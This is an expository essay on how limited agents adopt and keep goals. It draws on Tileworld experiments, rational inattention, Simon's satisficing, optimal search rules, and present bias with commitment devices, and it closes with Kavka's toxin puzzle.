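These experiments compare limited agents with each other, so they don't show how far each falls short of the best possible performance. In *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent*, Simari and Parsons looked for a benchmark by modelling the simplified Tileworld as a Markov decision process. An ideal agent would follow the optimal policy for this process.

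On an n × n grid, the agent can be on any of n² squares, and each square may or may not contain a hole, so there are n² × 2^(n²) states. This is about a million for a 4 × 4 grid, 839 million for 5 × 5 and 10¹⁶ for 7 × 7. For the 20 × 20 grid that Schut and Wooldridge used, it is about 10¹²³. Simari and Parsons judged that it was feasible to calculate the optimal policy directly only up to 4 × 4 or perhaps 5 × 5.

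For larger grids, they had to approximate it. One method was to find the best policy for an agent that notices only the closest one, two or three holes. Another was to surround the agent with four overlapping 4 × 4 grids, solve each exactly and follow the most promising of the four recommendations.

On a 7 × 7 grid, the best approximation, which considered the three closest holes, did better than Schut's adaptive agent, even when planning took that agent no time. On a 20 × 20 grid, the adaptive agent did much better than the approximations in slow worlds and never did worse, even though each plan took it two time steps. In the fastest worlds the scores were close, partly because holes disappeared before any agent could reach them.

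The small-grid result fits the argument about ideal agents, since an agent with a good enough policy had no need for intentions. The large-grid result is harder to interpret, because the adaptive agent could see every square, whereas the agent with the four small grids could see only three squares in each direction. The second agent's defeat may have had more to do with its limited view than with its lack of commitment. Comparing bold and cautious agents is a better test of commitment, because both see the whole grid.

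Simari and Parsons (2006), in *On the relationship between MDPs and the BDI architecture*, examine how intentions and policies are related in theory. Following an optimal policy from the agent's current state gives a sequence of actions that forms a plan, and the state it leads to can serve as the agent's intention. They also prove that if an agent can observe everything and its actions always have their intended effects, always choosing the most valuable intention and the most valuable plan for achieving it produces plans that match the optimal policy, as long as the agent and the policy break ties in the same way.

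Choosing the most valuable intention is difficult. In the usual design, an agent first chooses an intention and then plans how to carry it out. But to know which intention is best, it would need to know how much effort each would take and how likely each is to succeed, which it finds out only by planning. An agent with an optimal policy avoids this problem by doing all the computation in advance, while an agent with intentions thinks along the way and accepts that it will sometimes miss the best course.

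### A check that costs almost nothing

An agent needs estimates of p and g to use the reconsideration rule, and making them takes effort too. Like the compatibility filter in the 1988 architecture, this check has to take much less effort than deliberation, and Cariani proposes one that does.

Cariani proposes that an agent should reopen its decision if a rival option is better than the current one by more than a set threshold on at least one factor that is obvious to the agent, or nearly so. The factors are those that make an option desirable, such as the points for a hole and its distance, and each has its own threshold. Pollack and Ringuette's margin for points is a special case of this rule.

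Suppose the agent on the parcel round is walking to a post box 800 metres away when it sees another 100 metres down a side street. It can see at a glance that the second box is 700 metres closer. If its threshold for distance is 300 metres, it reconsiders. It may then remember that the last collection from the nearer box has already gone, and keep to its original plan.

With well-chosen thresholds, the agent can roughly follow the reconsideration rule without estimating p and g each time. For example, if reconsidering options that pass the check changes the agent's decision a quarter of the time, and the average gain is then 2, the expected gain is 0.5, which exceeds the 0.3 lost by reconsidering.

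The check will miss an option that is slightly better in several ways but much better overall. It can also miss an option whose value depends on the agent's wider aims. In one of Cariani's examples, the agent only needs to reach a certain total. Suppose it needs one more point and is heading for a five-point hole ten steps away when a one-point hole appears eight steps away. The new hole would let the agent finish sooner, but it may not pass either threshold because it is worth fewer points and is only a little closer.

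Cariani responds by counting progress towards the total as a further factor. This works, but every added factor adds to the effort of checking, and someone has to think of each one in advance. Cariani offers no simulations of the proposal, but calls for comparing it with rival proposals in Tileworld and elsewhere.

### Is it rational to hold firm when reopening would pay?

When the friend's coffee was worth 1.5, the committed agent declined the invitation without weighing it and ended up with 0.9. Reconsidering would have left it with 1.2. Suppose the agent declined because it habitually turns down casual invitations on its way to post a letter, and this habit generally serves it well. Was it irrational to decline?

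People seldom decide whether to reconsider an intention, and usually their habits settle the matter. In a passage that Cariani quotes, Bratman proposes to judge these habits broadly by their consequences, and to judge particular cases by the habits. If someone keeps to an intention without reflecting on it, Bratman thinks this is rational as long as it comes from habits of reconsideration that are reasonable for them to have.

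This kind of two-level view faces an objection that the philosopher J. J. C. Smart raised in ethics. Some utilitarians judge actions by rules, and judge the rules by how much good they do. Smart asked why anyone should follow such a rule when they know that breaking it would do more good. He thought that if the rule's whole point was to do good, following it in such a case was "rule worship". Similarly, if firm intentions are valuable only because they benefit the agent, it seems perverse for the agent to keep one that it knows it would be better off changing.

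To avoid this objection, Bratman restricts his two-level view to cases where the agent doesn't reflect. The view covers an agent that declines the invitation out of habit. If the agent has already worked out that coffee would be better, its habits no longer justify posting the letter.

The reconsideration rule supports the same distinction. Before the agent thinks about the invitation, it doesn't know what the coffee is worth. Suppose one invitation in ten is this good and the others are worth nothing. Accepting a good one would gain the agent 1.5 − 0.9 = 0.6, so the expected gain from reconsidering is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, less than the 0.3 the agent loses by reconsidering. Declining was therefore right given what the agent knew, though unlucky. But if the agent already knows that the coffee is worth 1.5, it has nothing left to work out, so k is 0 and it should go. In ordinary cases like this,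 a good policy of holding firm doesn't require the agent to do anything it knows to be worse.

The philosophers Edward McClennen and David Gauthier defend a stronger kind of firmness. They think it can be rational to form an intention because having it is beneficial, and then to carry it out even though something else would be better by then. The clearest case is the toxin puzzle, which the argument about ideal agents excluded. An agent with this firmness can sincerely intend to drink the toxin and so gets the money, but an agent that expects to refuse the toxin later can't form the intention.

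Bratman objects that this is rule worship again. By the afternoon, the money is either in the account or not, and drinking the toxin can only make the agent ill. Supporters of McClennen's view can reply that their agent ends up a million dollars richer. They can also deny that it is blindly following a rule, because when it formed the intention, it took into account that drinking would be worse for it than not drinking. Nothing has changed since, so it is just refusing to reopen a question it has already considered properly.

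This is a good reason for the agent not to reconsider, but it is less clear that it is a reason to drink. Refusing to reconsider normally saves an agent the effort of working out which option is better, but here the agent has known that all along. The defence therefore still depends on the claim that an action can be rational because it belongs to a beneficial plan, which Bratman disputes.

Bratman conjectures that the stronger view may suit the design of artificial planners better than it suits people. A designer can choose a policy once and judge it by the machine's performance over its whole working life, as the Tileworld experimenters did. If someone were paying machines for their intentions, the best design could be a machine that always carried them out. But that would give the designer a reason to build the machine, and McClennen would still have to show that the machine had a reason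 to drink the toxin.

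## How do limited attention and a search for "good enough" decide which goals are taken up?

An agent seldom takes up a goal without looking into it first. On any given day, the agent on the parcel round could post a letter, return a library book or call on a neighbour, but it can't look into every such errand. Which ones it pursues depends partly on what it pays attention to and partly on when it stops looking for something better.

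### An agent that never looks

Suppose the agent makes its round every day, with a new letter in the bag each time. Posting the letter is still worth 2.4, but the utility lost by making the detour, c, now varies from day to day and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 6. The agent has to check for roadworks and diversions to find out that day's c.

If checking took no effort, the agent would check every day and make the detour whenever c was below 2.4, which would be on 40% of days. On those days c would average 1.2, so the detour would gain 2.4 − 1.2 = 1.2. Averaged over all days, the gain is:

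0.4 × 1.2 = 0.48

A check is therefore worth 0.48. If checking lowers the agent's utility by 0.3, the agent should check every day and will come out 0.18 ahead. If it lowers utility by 0.5, the agent should never check. It also shouldn't make the detour without checking, because c averages 3 and the detour would lose it 0.6 on average. So it goes straight on every day and never posts a letter, even though it values the arrival of every letter at 3 and the detour would have been worthwhile on two days out of five.

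A small change could start the agent posting letters. If a new sign at the crossing showed the state of the roads, and reading it lowered utility by only 0.1, the agent would read it every day and begin posting two letters in five. To an onlooker, it would seem to have taken up a new goal, but its utilities and its beliefs about how c varies would not have changed. The woman who put off learning Portuguese for years may have started for a similar reason, perhaps because a leaflet about evening classes came through her door and she no longer had to look for a class.

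The result also depends on how often c changes. If c stayed the same from Monday to Friday, one check would cover all five days and be worth 5 × 0.48 = 2.4. An agent should therefore put more effort into learning things that will stay true for a while.

### Choosing how much to learn

A real agent has more choice than this. It could glance down the road, ask a passer-by or study a map. The theory of rational inattention lets an agent choose both what to learn about and how much. In *Implications of rational inattention*, Sims (2003) proposed a version in which a person's observations affect her actions only through a channel that carries a limited amount of information. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021) explain in *Rational Inattention* that such a person can't avoid mistakes but can choose which kinds to guard against.

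The theory usually measures uncertainty by entropy. If the possibilities have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is −Σ p log p. It is about 0.69 for two equally likely possibilities and about 1.39 for four. The amount of information an agent takes in is the average fall in its entropy, and each unit lowers the agent's utility by λ.

Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, worked out how an agent behaves if it chooses its information optimally at this price. The probability that it takes option i is:

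P(i) = exp((vᵢ + αᵢ)/λ) / Σ exp((vⱼ + αⱼ)/λ)

Here exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x, and the sum runs over all the options. The actual payoff of option i is vᵢ. The term αᵢ is a bonus for options that looked promising before the agent learned anything, and it doesn't depend on how good they really are. When λ is low, the agent's choices follow the actual payoffs closely. As λ rises, the choices depend more on what the agent believed beforehand.

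To apply this to the letter, suppose c is either 1 or 5, with equal probability. The average is still 3. The detour gains the agent 1.4 on a clear day and loses it 2.6 on a blocked one. These are the chances that the agent makes the detour:

| Price of information (λ) | On a clear day | On a blocked day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 71% | 4% |
| 2 | 33% | 6% |
| 3.2 | 0% | 0% |

If λ is 1, finding out for certain what kind of day it is would gain the agent 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7, but the 0.69 deducted for the information would cancel nearly all of that. The agent does better by forming a rough impression, which gains 0.44 with a deduction of 0.27, for a net gain of 0.17, although on 29% of clear days it wrongly goes straight on. Doubling every payoff has the same effect on the agent's choices as halving λ, so an agent attends more closely when more is at stake.

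Matějka and McKay also show that adding a new option can make an agent more likely to choose an old one. This can happen in the simple checking example, where the agent skips a check worth 0.48 because making it would use up 0.5 of utility. If the same check also showed whether the library is open, and knowing that were worth another 0.1, the check would be worth 0.58. The agent would then make the check and begin to post letters, even though it values them no more than before.

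### Options that get no attention at all

When λ is 3.2, the detour drops out of the agent's consideration set, which contains only the options it actually compares. Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2016), in *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets and Stochastic Choice*, give the exact condition for this. Let Pⱼ be how often the agent chooses option j overall. Then option i satisfies

E[exp(vᵢ/λ) / Σ Pⱼ exp(vⱼ/λ)] ≤ 1

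where E means the average over all the situations the agent might be in. The two sides are equal for every option that the agent ever chooses. If the left side is below 1, the agent leaves the option out altogether.

An agent that always goes straight on gets 0 whatever the road is like, so the denominator is 1. It will keep ignoring the detour if

0.5 × exp(1.4/λ) + 0.5 × exp(−2.6/λ) < 1

The left side is 1.008 when λ is 3 and 0.996 when λ is 3.2, so the agent stops considering the detour somewhere in between. If c were 3 every day, the detour would always lose 0.6 and the agent would ignore it whatever the value of λ. When c varies around the same average, the agent can gain by picking out the clear days. A goal whose difficulty varies can therefore get attention when a steadily difficult one doesn't.

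In one example from Caplin and colleagues, exactly one of ten goods is worth 1 to a consumer and the others are worth nothing. She thinks the first good is the most likely to be the valuable one, and each later good is 0.8 times as likely as the one before it. When λ is 1, she considers only the first three. There is a 45% chance that the valuable good is among the other seven, but she learns nothing about them and never chooses them. The third good, which she considers, is only slightly more likely to be valuable than the fourth, which she ignores (14% versus 11%). Even when the valuable good is among the first three, she often picks the wrong one, so overall she chooses the valuable good only 31% of the time.

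Making information easier to get doesn't always bring more options into consideration. Caplin and colleagues also describe a choice between a safe option worth 5.5 and five risky ones, each equally likely to be worth 10 or 0. When λ is 30, the consumer considers only the safe option, which saves her the trouble of learning about the others. When λ is 20, she considers all six. When it is 2, she considers only the risky ones, because discovering that all five are bad would take too much effort. When it is 1, she considers all six again, because she can now make that discovery and fall back on the safe option.

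Other models treat attention as random. In *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2014), each option has a fixed probability of coming to the agent's attention, and the agent takes the best option it notices. Suppose coffee with a friend comes to mind on 50% of days and posting a letter on 70%, independently of each other, and the agent prefers coffee. It will have coffee on 50% of days and post the letter on 0.5 × 0.7 = 35%. If the friend moves away, it will post the letter on 70% of days, but if there are no more letters to post, it will still have coffee on only 50%. Manzini and Mariotti prove that an observer with enough data on choices from different sets of options can work out both what the agent prefers and how often it notices each option. The observer can therefore tell whether someone rarely posts letters because she cares little about them or because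 they rarely come to mind.

### Why attention alone does not make an agent persist

These models explain how an agent can value many outcomes and act on only a few, but none involves goal adoption. Suppose two agents with the same beliefs and utilities spend the same amount of attention on gathering information. One gets the impression that the road is clear and makes the detour, while the other doesn't. Their beliefs about the road now differ, so the case fails the test for adoption, which requires the same beliefs. If they had got the same impression, they would have made the same choice.

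Manzini and Mariotti's model comes closer, because two agents with the same beliefs and utilities can act differently if only one of them thinks of the letter. But nothing in the model makes that agent keep walking to the post box. If coffee comes to its attention at the next corner, it will go for coffee instead, just as the other agent would.

An agent could become more persistent by keeping its consideration set from one choice to the next. If the set held only the letter and the parcel when the agent left the crossing, and the agent kept that set, it would turn down coffee without weighing it. The agent would then be using the set as a compatibility filter, and it would persist because it had stored the set.

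In people, attention may do some of this storing. Altmann and Trafton, in *Memory for goals*, model a person's current goal as an item in memory that competes with the remains of earlier goals, so a new goal needs time to become strong enough to overcome their interference. Someone who has just spent that time on a goal differs internally from someone who hasn't, even if they value the same things. This difference could keep guiding what each of them does, and it would then count as goal adoption. Only experiments can show how far people's attention works this way.

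### Searching for something good enough

Dean (2022), in *Rational Inattention Lecture 1*, thinks consideration sets are a good model of choosing among many simple options but not among a few complicated ones. In one of Dean's examples, there are either 47 or 53 red dots. One bet pays 20 if there are 47, and another pays 10 if there are 53. Nobody would overlook either bet, so the effort goes into counting the dots. When there are many simple options, most of the effort goes into looking through them.

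Herbert Simon proposed a way to shorten such a search in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). He saw no evidence that people facing complex choices perform the calculations the classical theory requires. In his model, the agent divides outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, examines its options one at a time and takes the first satisfactory option. This is called satisficing, and the standard an option has to meet is called the agent's aspiration level.

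Someone selling a house, for example, might be satisfied with any price above $15,000, even though she would rather get $25,000 than $16,000. Simon points out that offers may arrive one at a time, and she may have to accept or refuse each before she sees the next. In that case, she only needs to decide the lowest price she will accept.

The aspiration level rises when the agent easily finds satisfactory options and falls when it doesn't, so an agent that keeps failing will eventually accept something. The agent can also respond to failure by considering more options without lowering its aspiration level. Simon describes an agent as more persistent the more it relies on widening its search.

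A similar method greatly reduced the search when Simon tried it on two chess positions. Eight moves by each player can be played in about 10²⁴ different ways, but because he looked for a good move instead of the best one, he had to examine fewer than 100.

Simon also worked out the best acceptance price for a seller who knows how likely each offer is. On any day, it equals the amount she can expect to get if she doesn't sell that day. Suppose she has three days, gets one offer a day and thinks every price from $10,000 to $20,000 is equally likely. On the last day she has to take the offer she gets, which averages $15,000, so on the second day she should refuse anything less than $15,000. If she reaches the second day, she can then expect $16,250 on average, so that should be her acceptance price on the first day. A seller who doesn't know the odds can't do this calculation. Simon expects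 her to start with a high price, watch the offers and adjust.

### The best place to stop

Searching often has a cost but no deadline. If the agent knows how the options vary and how much each look costs, it can calculate the best standard. It should stop once it has found an option worth at least z, where

cost = E[max(v − z, 0)]

The right side is the average gain from looking at one more option when the best option so far is worth exactly z. The gain is v − z if the new option is better and zero otherwise.

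Suppose values are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and each look subtracts 0.02 from the agent's payoff. The next option has a 1 − z chance of beating z and, if it does, beats it by (1 − z)/2 on average. The agent should stop at the value of z where the expected gain from another look equals the deduction, so (1 − z)²/2 = 0.02 and z is 0.8. If a look subtracted 0.08, z would be only 0.6. With ten options and a deduction of 0.02, an agent that stops at 0.8 averages about 0.79 net of search. If it always examined all ten, it would average only 0.71, because the extra looks would subtract more than the better option added.

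The economist Martin Weitzman extended this rule in 1979 to options whose values vary by different amounts and whose inspection reduces the payoff by different amounts. Each option has its own z, and the agent inspects the options in order, starting with the highest z. It stops when it has found something at least as good as the z of every option it hasn't inspected. This also explains why the agent on the parcel round never checks. When c is spread evenly from 0 to 6 and a check takes 0.5 off the payoff, z for the detour is −0.05, which is less than the 0 the agent gets by going straight on. If a check takes off only 0.3, z is 0.5, and the agent should check.

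An optimal searcher with a fixed z looks much like a satisficer, and it is an open question whether satisficing is anything more than maximising with search costs. But after five poor options in a row, Simon's agent would lower its standard, while an optimal searcher that already knew how values were distributed would attribute them to bad luck and keep looking for 0.8. The optimal searcher's standard also wouldn't depend on whether there were ten options or forty.

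People might also search well without calculating very far ahead. In *Costly Information Acquisition*, Gabaix, Laibson and colleagues (2006) tested a rule under which people treat each next set of looks as their last chance to search. In the example with values from 0 to 1, someone who followed this rule one look at a time would also stop at 0.8, since another look is worth taking only if the best option so far is worth less than 0.8.

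### Do people satisfice?

Because a person's final choice doesn't show how she searched, the experiment in *Search and Satisficing* (Caplin, Dean and Martin, 2011) also recorded what people would have chosen during the search. Students at New York University chose among 10, 20 or 40 sums of money, each written out in words as either three or seven additions and subtractions. The amounts averaged about $4 and never exceeded $35.

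In the ordinary version, 22 students made 657 choices with no time limit. They missed the best option 38% of the time, and 65% when there were 40 options with seven operations each. In the version that recorded the search, 76 students could change their selection whenever they liked for up to two minutes. The computer then picked a moment at random and counted the option selected at that moment, so students had a reason to always keep the best option they had found so far selected.

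If people work out one option at a time, they should switch only to more valuable ones. Almost 70% of the students did so in over 90% of their switches. Caplin and colleagues then estimated the value at which students stopped searching:

| Number of options | Three operations | Seven operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $9.54 | $6.36 |
| 20 | $11.18 | $9.95 |
| 40 | $15.54 | $10.84 |

These standards correctly predicted whether a student would stop or continue about 86% of the time for the simpler sums and 78% for the harder ones, compared with 50% for guessing. The time students had spent was a much poorer predictor. Those who found a valuable option at once stopped quickly, whereas a fixed time limit would have kept them searching. Caplin and colleagues also considered whether students had looked at every option and miscalculated. That would have required very large errors, and it wouldn't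 explain why students almost always switched to something better.

Most of these students did satisfice, but they don't seem to have chosen the best standard. They were right to accept less when the sums were harder, because each option took more effort to check. But the optimal standard doesn't depend on the number of options, and theirs rose steeply with it. In the ordinary version, their standard was $10.05 for ten simple sums and $16.38 for forty. For both to be optimal for someone who only wanted to maximise money minus the cost of effort, checking an option would have to cost about 32 cents with ten sums and 6 cents with forty, although the sums were equally hard. Perhaps students expected a long list to contain something really good and kept looking until they found it.

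The version with the random moment provides another test. As the two minutes run out, further searching is less and less likely to affect what a student gets, so the best standard falls. Caplin and colleagues found no sign that the students' standards fell. They suggest that people may satisfice for Simon's original reason, because it is a rule of thumb that works well enough in many settings. (The estimates assume that everyone facing the same type of list had the same average standard, and a few students fitted this badly.)

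The option a satisficer picks also depends on the order in which it looks. About half of the students worked down the screen from the top, and these students did worse when the best option was near the bottom. Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011), in *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure*, tracked people's eyes as they chose under time pressure and found that they looked more often at certain parts of the display, which biased their choices. People chose well among the items they saw, and their stopping rule had features of both optimal search and satisficing.

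Web browsing records could be used to test satisficing outside the laboratory. According to *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data* (Dean, 2017), a satisficer should choose the last option it looked at, unless it has looked at all of them, and should be less likely to keep searching when its best option so far is better. The first prediction holds only if the satisficer's standard stays fixed. If a shopper's standard falls during a long search, she may go back to an option she rejected earlier.

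### Finishing one goal and starting the next

In these experiments a round was over as soon as the student had chosen, so nobody had to stick to a choice. Posting a letter or learning Portuguese takes time, and the agent has to keep at it while other things it values wait. Simon (1967), in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, used satisficing to explain how people manage this. He assumed that the mind can do only a few things at once, so one pursuit usually has to end before another can begin. It can end in four ways:

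- The person achieves the goal completely, as when a chess player finds a checkmate.
- She achieves it well enough, for instance by finding a move that wins at least a pawn.
- She runs out of patience after a certain time, and perhaps takes the best option so far.
- She gets discouraged because every method she had for achieving it has failed.

If a new goal comes up in the meantime, it joins a queue. This works if the person's goals need only a small part of her time and come up well before they are urgent. She also needs a way to notice emergencies. Hunger or a sudden loud noise can interrupt whatever she is doing, and she may not return to it.

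Without a standard for "well enough", the agent on the parcel round might never get to its second errand. If it wants to use the best post box in town, it could spend all day comparing boxes while the library book stays in its bag. If it only wants a box with a collection today, it can post the letter at the first one it finds and turn to the book. An ideal agent doesn't need this standard because it compares everything instantly, but limited machines do. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) lists runaway use of resources among the recurring failures of AI agents.

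Simon's queue passes the test for goal adoption. Suppose two agents have the same beliefs and utilities. Each has found that the letter and the library book are both good enough, but neither has worked out which is better. If one has already started on the letter and the other on the book, they go different ways from the same crossing. Each keeps going until it finishes its errand, loses patience or runs out of methods.

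An aspiration level without a queue doesn't pass the test, because a high standard doesn't commit an agent to any particular outcome. If two agents have the same beliefs, utilities and aspiration level and examine the same errands in the same order, they will pick the same one. Their aspiration levels might differ because one has had an easier morning, and then one may settle for the letter while the other keeps looking, even though their beliefs and utilities are the same.

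An agent can also form an intention by stopping its planning. *Decision Theoretic Planning and the Bounded Rationality of BDI Agents* (Boella, 2002) describes an agent that begins with rough plans and gradually fills in the details. At first, it knows only the best and worst results each plan might have. Adding detail narrows this range but takes time, and delay makes every plan worse. When the agent estimates that further planning would lose more than it gains, it stops, and the plan it has by then becomes its intention.

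Suppose the agent gives three times as much weight to a plan's worst result as to its best. Its rough plan for posting the letter would gain between 0.3 and 1.5, which scores 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.6. After one round of planning, the range would be 0.6 to 1.2, which scores 0.75. After another, it would be 0.6 to 0.8, which scores only 0.65 because the agent would have to set out later. So the agent should plan for one round and then go, even though it hasn't settled every detail.

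Boella uses this to argue against Bratman, who thinks that even an agent's strongest desire doesn't settle what it will do. On Boella's account, an intention needs no separate attitude of commitment. The agent keeps to its plan because the part that manages its thinking stops it from looking for another. If it unexpectedly gained ten minutes, more planning might become worthwhile, and it could reconsider the plan while valuing the letter as much as before.

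## What do commitment devices add when preferences change over time?

In the cases so far, limited agents kept to a goal because reconsidering it took effort. An agent that could think without effort would not have that reason. But the argument about ideal agents assumed that utilities stay the same, and people's often change. Effortless thinking doesn't help someone who knows tonight what she wants to do tomorrow and also knows that by then she will want something else.

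Suppose an agent can do a task tomorrow that costs 6 in effort and pays 10 the day after. Suppose also that it always counts anything later than today at half its value. This is how the task looks on each day:

Today: 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = +2

Tomorrow: 0.5 × 10 − 6 = −1

So the agent plans the task today and refuses to start it tomorrow, although it has learned nothing new and made no arithmetic mistake. Economists call this present bias. Without the half weight, the task is worth 10 − 6 = +4 on both days, and the agent starts it.

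Impatience alone doesn't cause the reversal. An agent that halved the value of everything for each day of delay would value the task at 0.25 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = −0.5 today and −1 tomorrow, so it would never plan to do it. Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that discounting at a steady rate keeps plans consistent, while other patterns generally don't. The half-weight example follows a model that David Laibson made standard in 1997, which adds one extra drop in value between now and everything later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) cites experiments suggesting that people and other animals reverse their preferences. They prefer a large reward to a smaller, earlier one while both are far off, and switch when the smaller one is close.

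### Penalties and locks

A commitment device is an arrangement made now that removes or penalises a later choice. Suppose the agent arranges tonight for an immediate penalty tomorrow if it doesn't start the task. Tomorrow, starting will be worth −1 and not starting will be worth minus the penalty, so any penalty above 1 will get the agent to start. The agent then avoids the penalty and, by tonight's standards, gains 2. If the penalty came a day later, the agent would count it at half, so the penalty would have to be above 2.

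An ideal agent with stable preferences would start the task anyway, so a penalty for not starting can't improve what it does and can only do harm. If there is a 10% chance that the agent will be too ill to start and will incur a penalty of 1.5, the device lowers its expected utility by 0.15. Such an agent can't gain from any device that removes options or makes them worse, because it will choose tomorrow by the same standards it uses today.

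This applies only to an agent on its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a story by Derek Parfit in which a robber threatens a man's children to make him open his safe. The man swallows a drug that makes him temporarily irrational. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber's best move is to leave before the police arrive. The drug helps because it changes what the robber does. Bruxvoort (2023), in *Resolution and Resolve*, quotes a definition of commitment devices that excludes such cases. The definition requires that the agent would pay something just to make certain later choices more expensive, and that the arrangement has no strategic purpose towards others.

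Commitment devices differ in how much choice they leave. Someone who keeps failing to save for retirement could join a scheme that takes contributions out of her pay and charges her for withdrawing them. If she hates breaking promises, promising a friend to save may be enough. Odysseus wanted to hear the Sirens without steering towards them, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas. All of these change what the person can do later or what she will get for doing it. A resolution changes neither, so if it works, it has to work in some other way.

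### Sophisticated and resolute choice

A sophisticated agent predicts what it will want at each later point and considers only plans that it would carry out. In the example, it knows tonight that it won't start the task tomorrow. It will accept a suitable penalty if somebody offers one and otherwise give up on the task.

Sophistication can lead an agent to settle for an outcome she likes less than another. Bratman's example is Ann, who enjoys a beer with dinner and a book afterwards, but can't concentrate on the book if she has had more than one beer. Before dinner, she prefers one beer and the book to several beers and no book. After the first beer, she briefly prefers a second beer to the book. A sophisticated Ann can't count on stopping at one, so she may order water. Yet both before and during dinner, she may well prefer one beer and the book to water and the book.

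McClennen's alternative is resolute choice, in which an agent adopts the plan that looks best at the outset and carries it out unless something unforeseen happens. A resolute Ann has one beer, and a resolute agent starts the task without needing a penalty. McClennen and Gauthier argue that a rational agent follows the way of deliberating that best serves its concerns, even when this leads to an action that serves them less well than another would. Resolute choice also saves the time, energy and money needed to set up commitment devices.

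The resolute agent takes −1 tomorrow when it could have had 0, so it is not an ideal agent, which by definition takes an option of highest expected utility at the time of choice. A defender of resolute choice can ask why tomorrow's preferences should take priority. The agent wants the task done when it looks ahead from today, objects only tomorrow, and will be glad of the 10 the day after.

Bratman builds on this in his no-regret condition. Roughly, someone should keep to a plan if she will be glad at the end that she did and would regret having dropped it. Ann would regret the second beer, so she should stop at one. Alberts explains in *Bratman on Intending* that Bratman wants to avoid both sophistication, which stops Ann from even forming the plan that suits her, and resoluteness, which may require an agent to carry out a plan that does nobody any good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia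 of Philosophy, Bratman has more recently suggested that there may be rational pressure on Ann to change her preference at the table. If she did, she would want to stop at one beer and would need no resolve.

Resolute choice would be a clear case of goal adoption. Suppose two agents wake up with the same beliefs, the same half weight and the same task, and neither faces a penalty, but only one of them decided the day before to do the task. If agents can be resolute, that agent starts and the other doesn't, solely because of that decision. This would be true even if both could calculate without effort.

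### Holton's account of resolutions

On Richard Holton's account of how people manage to be resolute, which Bruxvoort examines, a resolution consists of two intentions. Someone who resolves to quit smoking intends to quit, and she also intends not to let anything deflect her from quitting. Holton thinks that temptation often corrupts people's judgement, so that when the time comes they think giving in would be best. The second intention entrenches the smoker's decision by responding to her reasons for not reconsidering it, rather than by giving her another reason to quit.

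Under the earlier rule for reconsidering, an agent gained on average whenever reconsidering changed its decision, and the only drawback was the effort of thinking. Here, a changed decision is worse by the standards the agent had when it made the plan. If it asks itself tomorrow whether the task is worth starting, it will calculate a value of −1 and give up. So tonight it has a reason to want not to reconsider tomorrow, even if reconsidering would take no effort.

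Alida Liberman objects that the second intention is no safer from temptation than the first. If the next episode of a television programme tempts someone to keep watching, it also tempts her to reconsider her resolution to turn the television off. Liberman proposes that a resolution is an intention together with a desire not to reconsider it. She thinks this desire can survive temptation because it comes from a separate desire to be someone who carries out her plans.

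Bruxvoort replies that temptation can overwhelm this desire too. Being effective doesn't require keeping every resolution, and an athlete who never departs from a training plan is likely to get injured or burn out. Bruxvoort concludes that the most rational way to resist temptation is to develop a character that isn't tempted.

Liberman's objection is strong when someone considers whether to reconsider each time she feels tempted. It is weaker when she has a habit of not raising the question, though the habit then serves much of the purpose that Holton gives to the second intention.

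The three proposals also have different implications for goal adoption. If Holton is right, a person who has made a resolution can act differently from someone with exactly the same desires who has not made one. On Liberman's account, a strong enough desire to follow through works like a penalty above 1 that the agent imposes on itself, so the two people have different utilities. Bruxvoort's untempted person wants to do the task all along and has nothing to resist.

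### Kavka's toxin puzzle

Resolve is harder to defend when nobody will be glad that you followed through. In Kavka's toxin puzzle, a billionaire offers you a million dollars if tonight you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day. You would get the money before the time for drinking, and could then change your mind. Kavka rules out the easy solutions of arranging a penalty for not drinking, hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention, or making yourself forget the facts.

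Most people would gladly drink the toxin for a million dollars, but the billionaire pays you for intending tonight to drink it tomorrow, whether or not you then drink it. Suppose the money is worth 100 to you and the illness −5. Tomorrow afternoon, drinking will take you from 100 to 95 if you have been paid, and from 0 to −5 if you haven't. You can work this out tonight, so you expect not to drink, and it is hard to see how you could intend to do something you are sure you won't do.

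The ban on penalties is essential, because a contract that fined you 10 for not drinking would make you prefer to drink when the time came. You could then sincerely intend to drink, and you would end up with 95. This commitment device would help even though your preferences don't change over time, because somebody else is responding to your state of mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that superstition could have the same effect. Someone who feared a jinx if she took the money and didn't drink might find the intention easy to form.

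van Hees and Roy analyse rewards for intending in two stages. They begin with cases in which the same action has different consequences depending on the intention behind it. In an example of Bratman's, two pilots drop bombs that will kill the children in a school. Terror Bomber wants to kill them in order to frighten the enemy. Strategic Bomber is aiming at a munitions plant next door and knows that the school will be destroyed too. Perhaps only Terror Bomber will face prosecution for war crimes, but an ordinary decision tree shows both pilots making the same move and getting the same payoff.

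Van Hees and Roy separate Terror Bomber from Strategic Bomber by adding an earlier chance event that determines whether the school is empty. Terror Bomber plans to bomb only if the children are there, while Strategic Bomber plans to bomb either way. Payoffs can then depend on the whole plan as well as on the outcome. The agent can still maximise expected value, as long as that value includes the consequences of having one plan instead of another.

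This doesn't yet cover the toxin puzzle, because there the agent has to decide whether to form an intention. Once forming the intention counts as a move, van Hees and Roy's postulates contradict each other, because the plan worth 100 is to form the intention and then not drink.

They prove that this conflict extends beyond the toxin case. Whenever an agent can decide to form an intention to do one thing and will later be able to do another, some set of payoffs makes their postulates incompatible. They conclude that the agent's preferences conflict with the requirement that its intentions be consistent with each other. Even an ideal agent could not satisfy both in such a case, so no amount of computing power would solve the puzzle.

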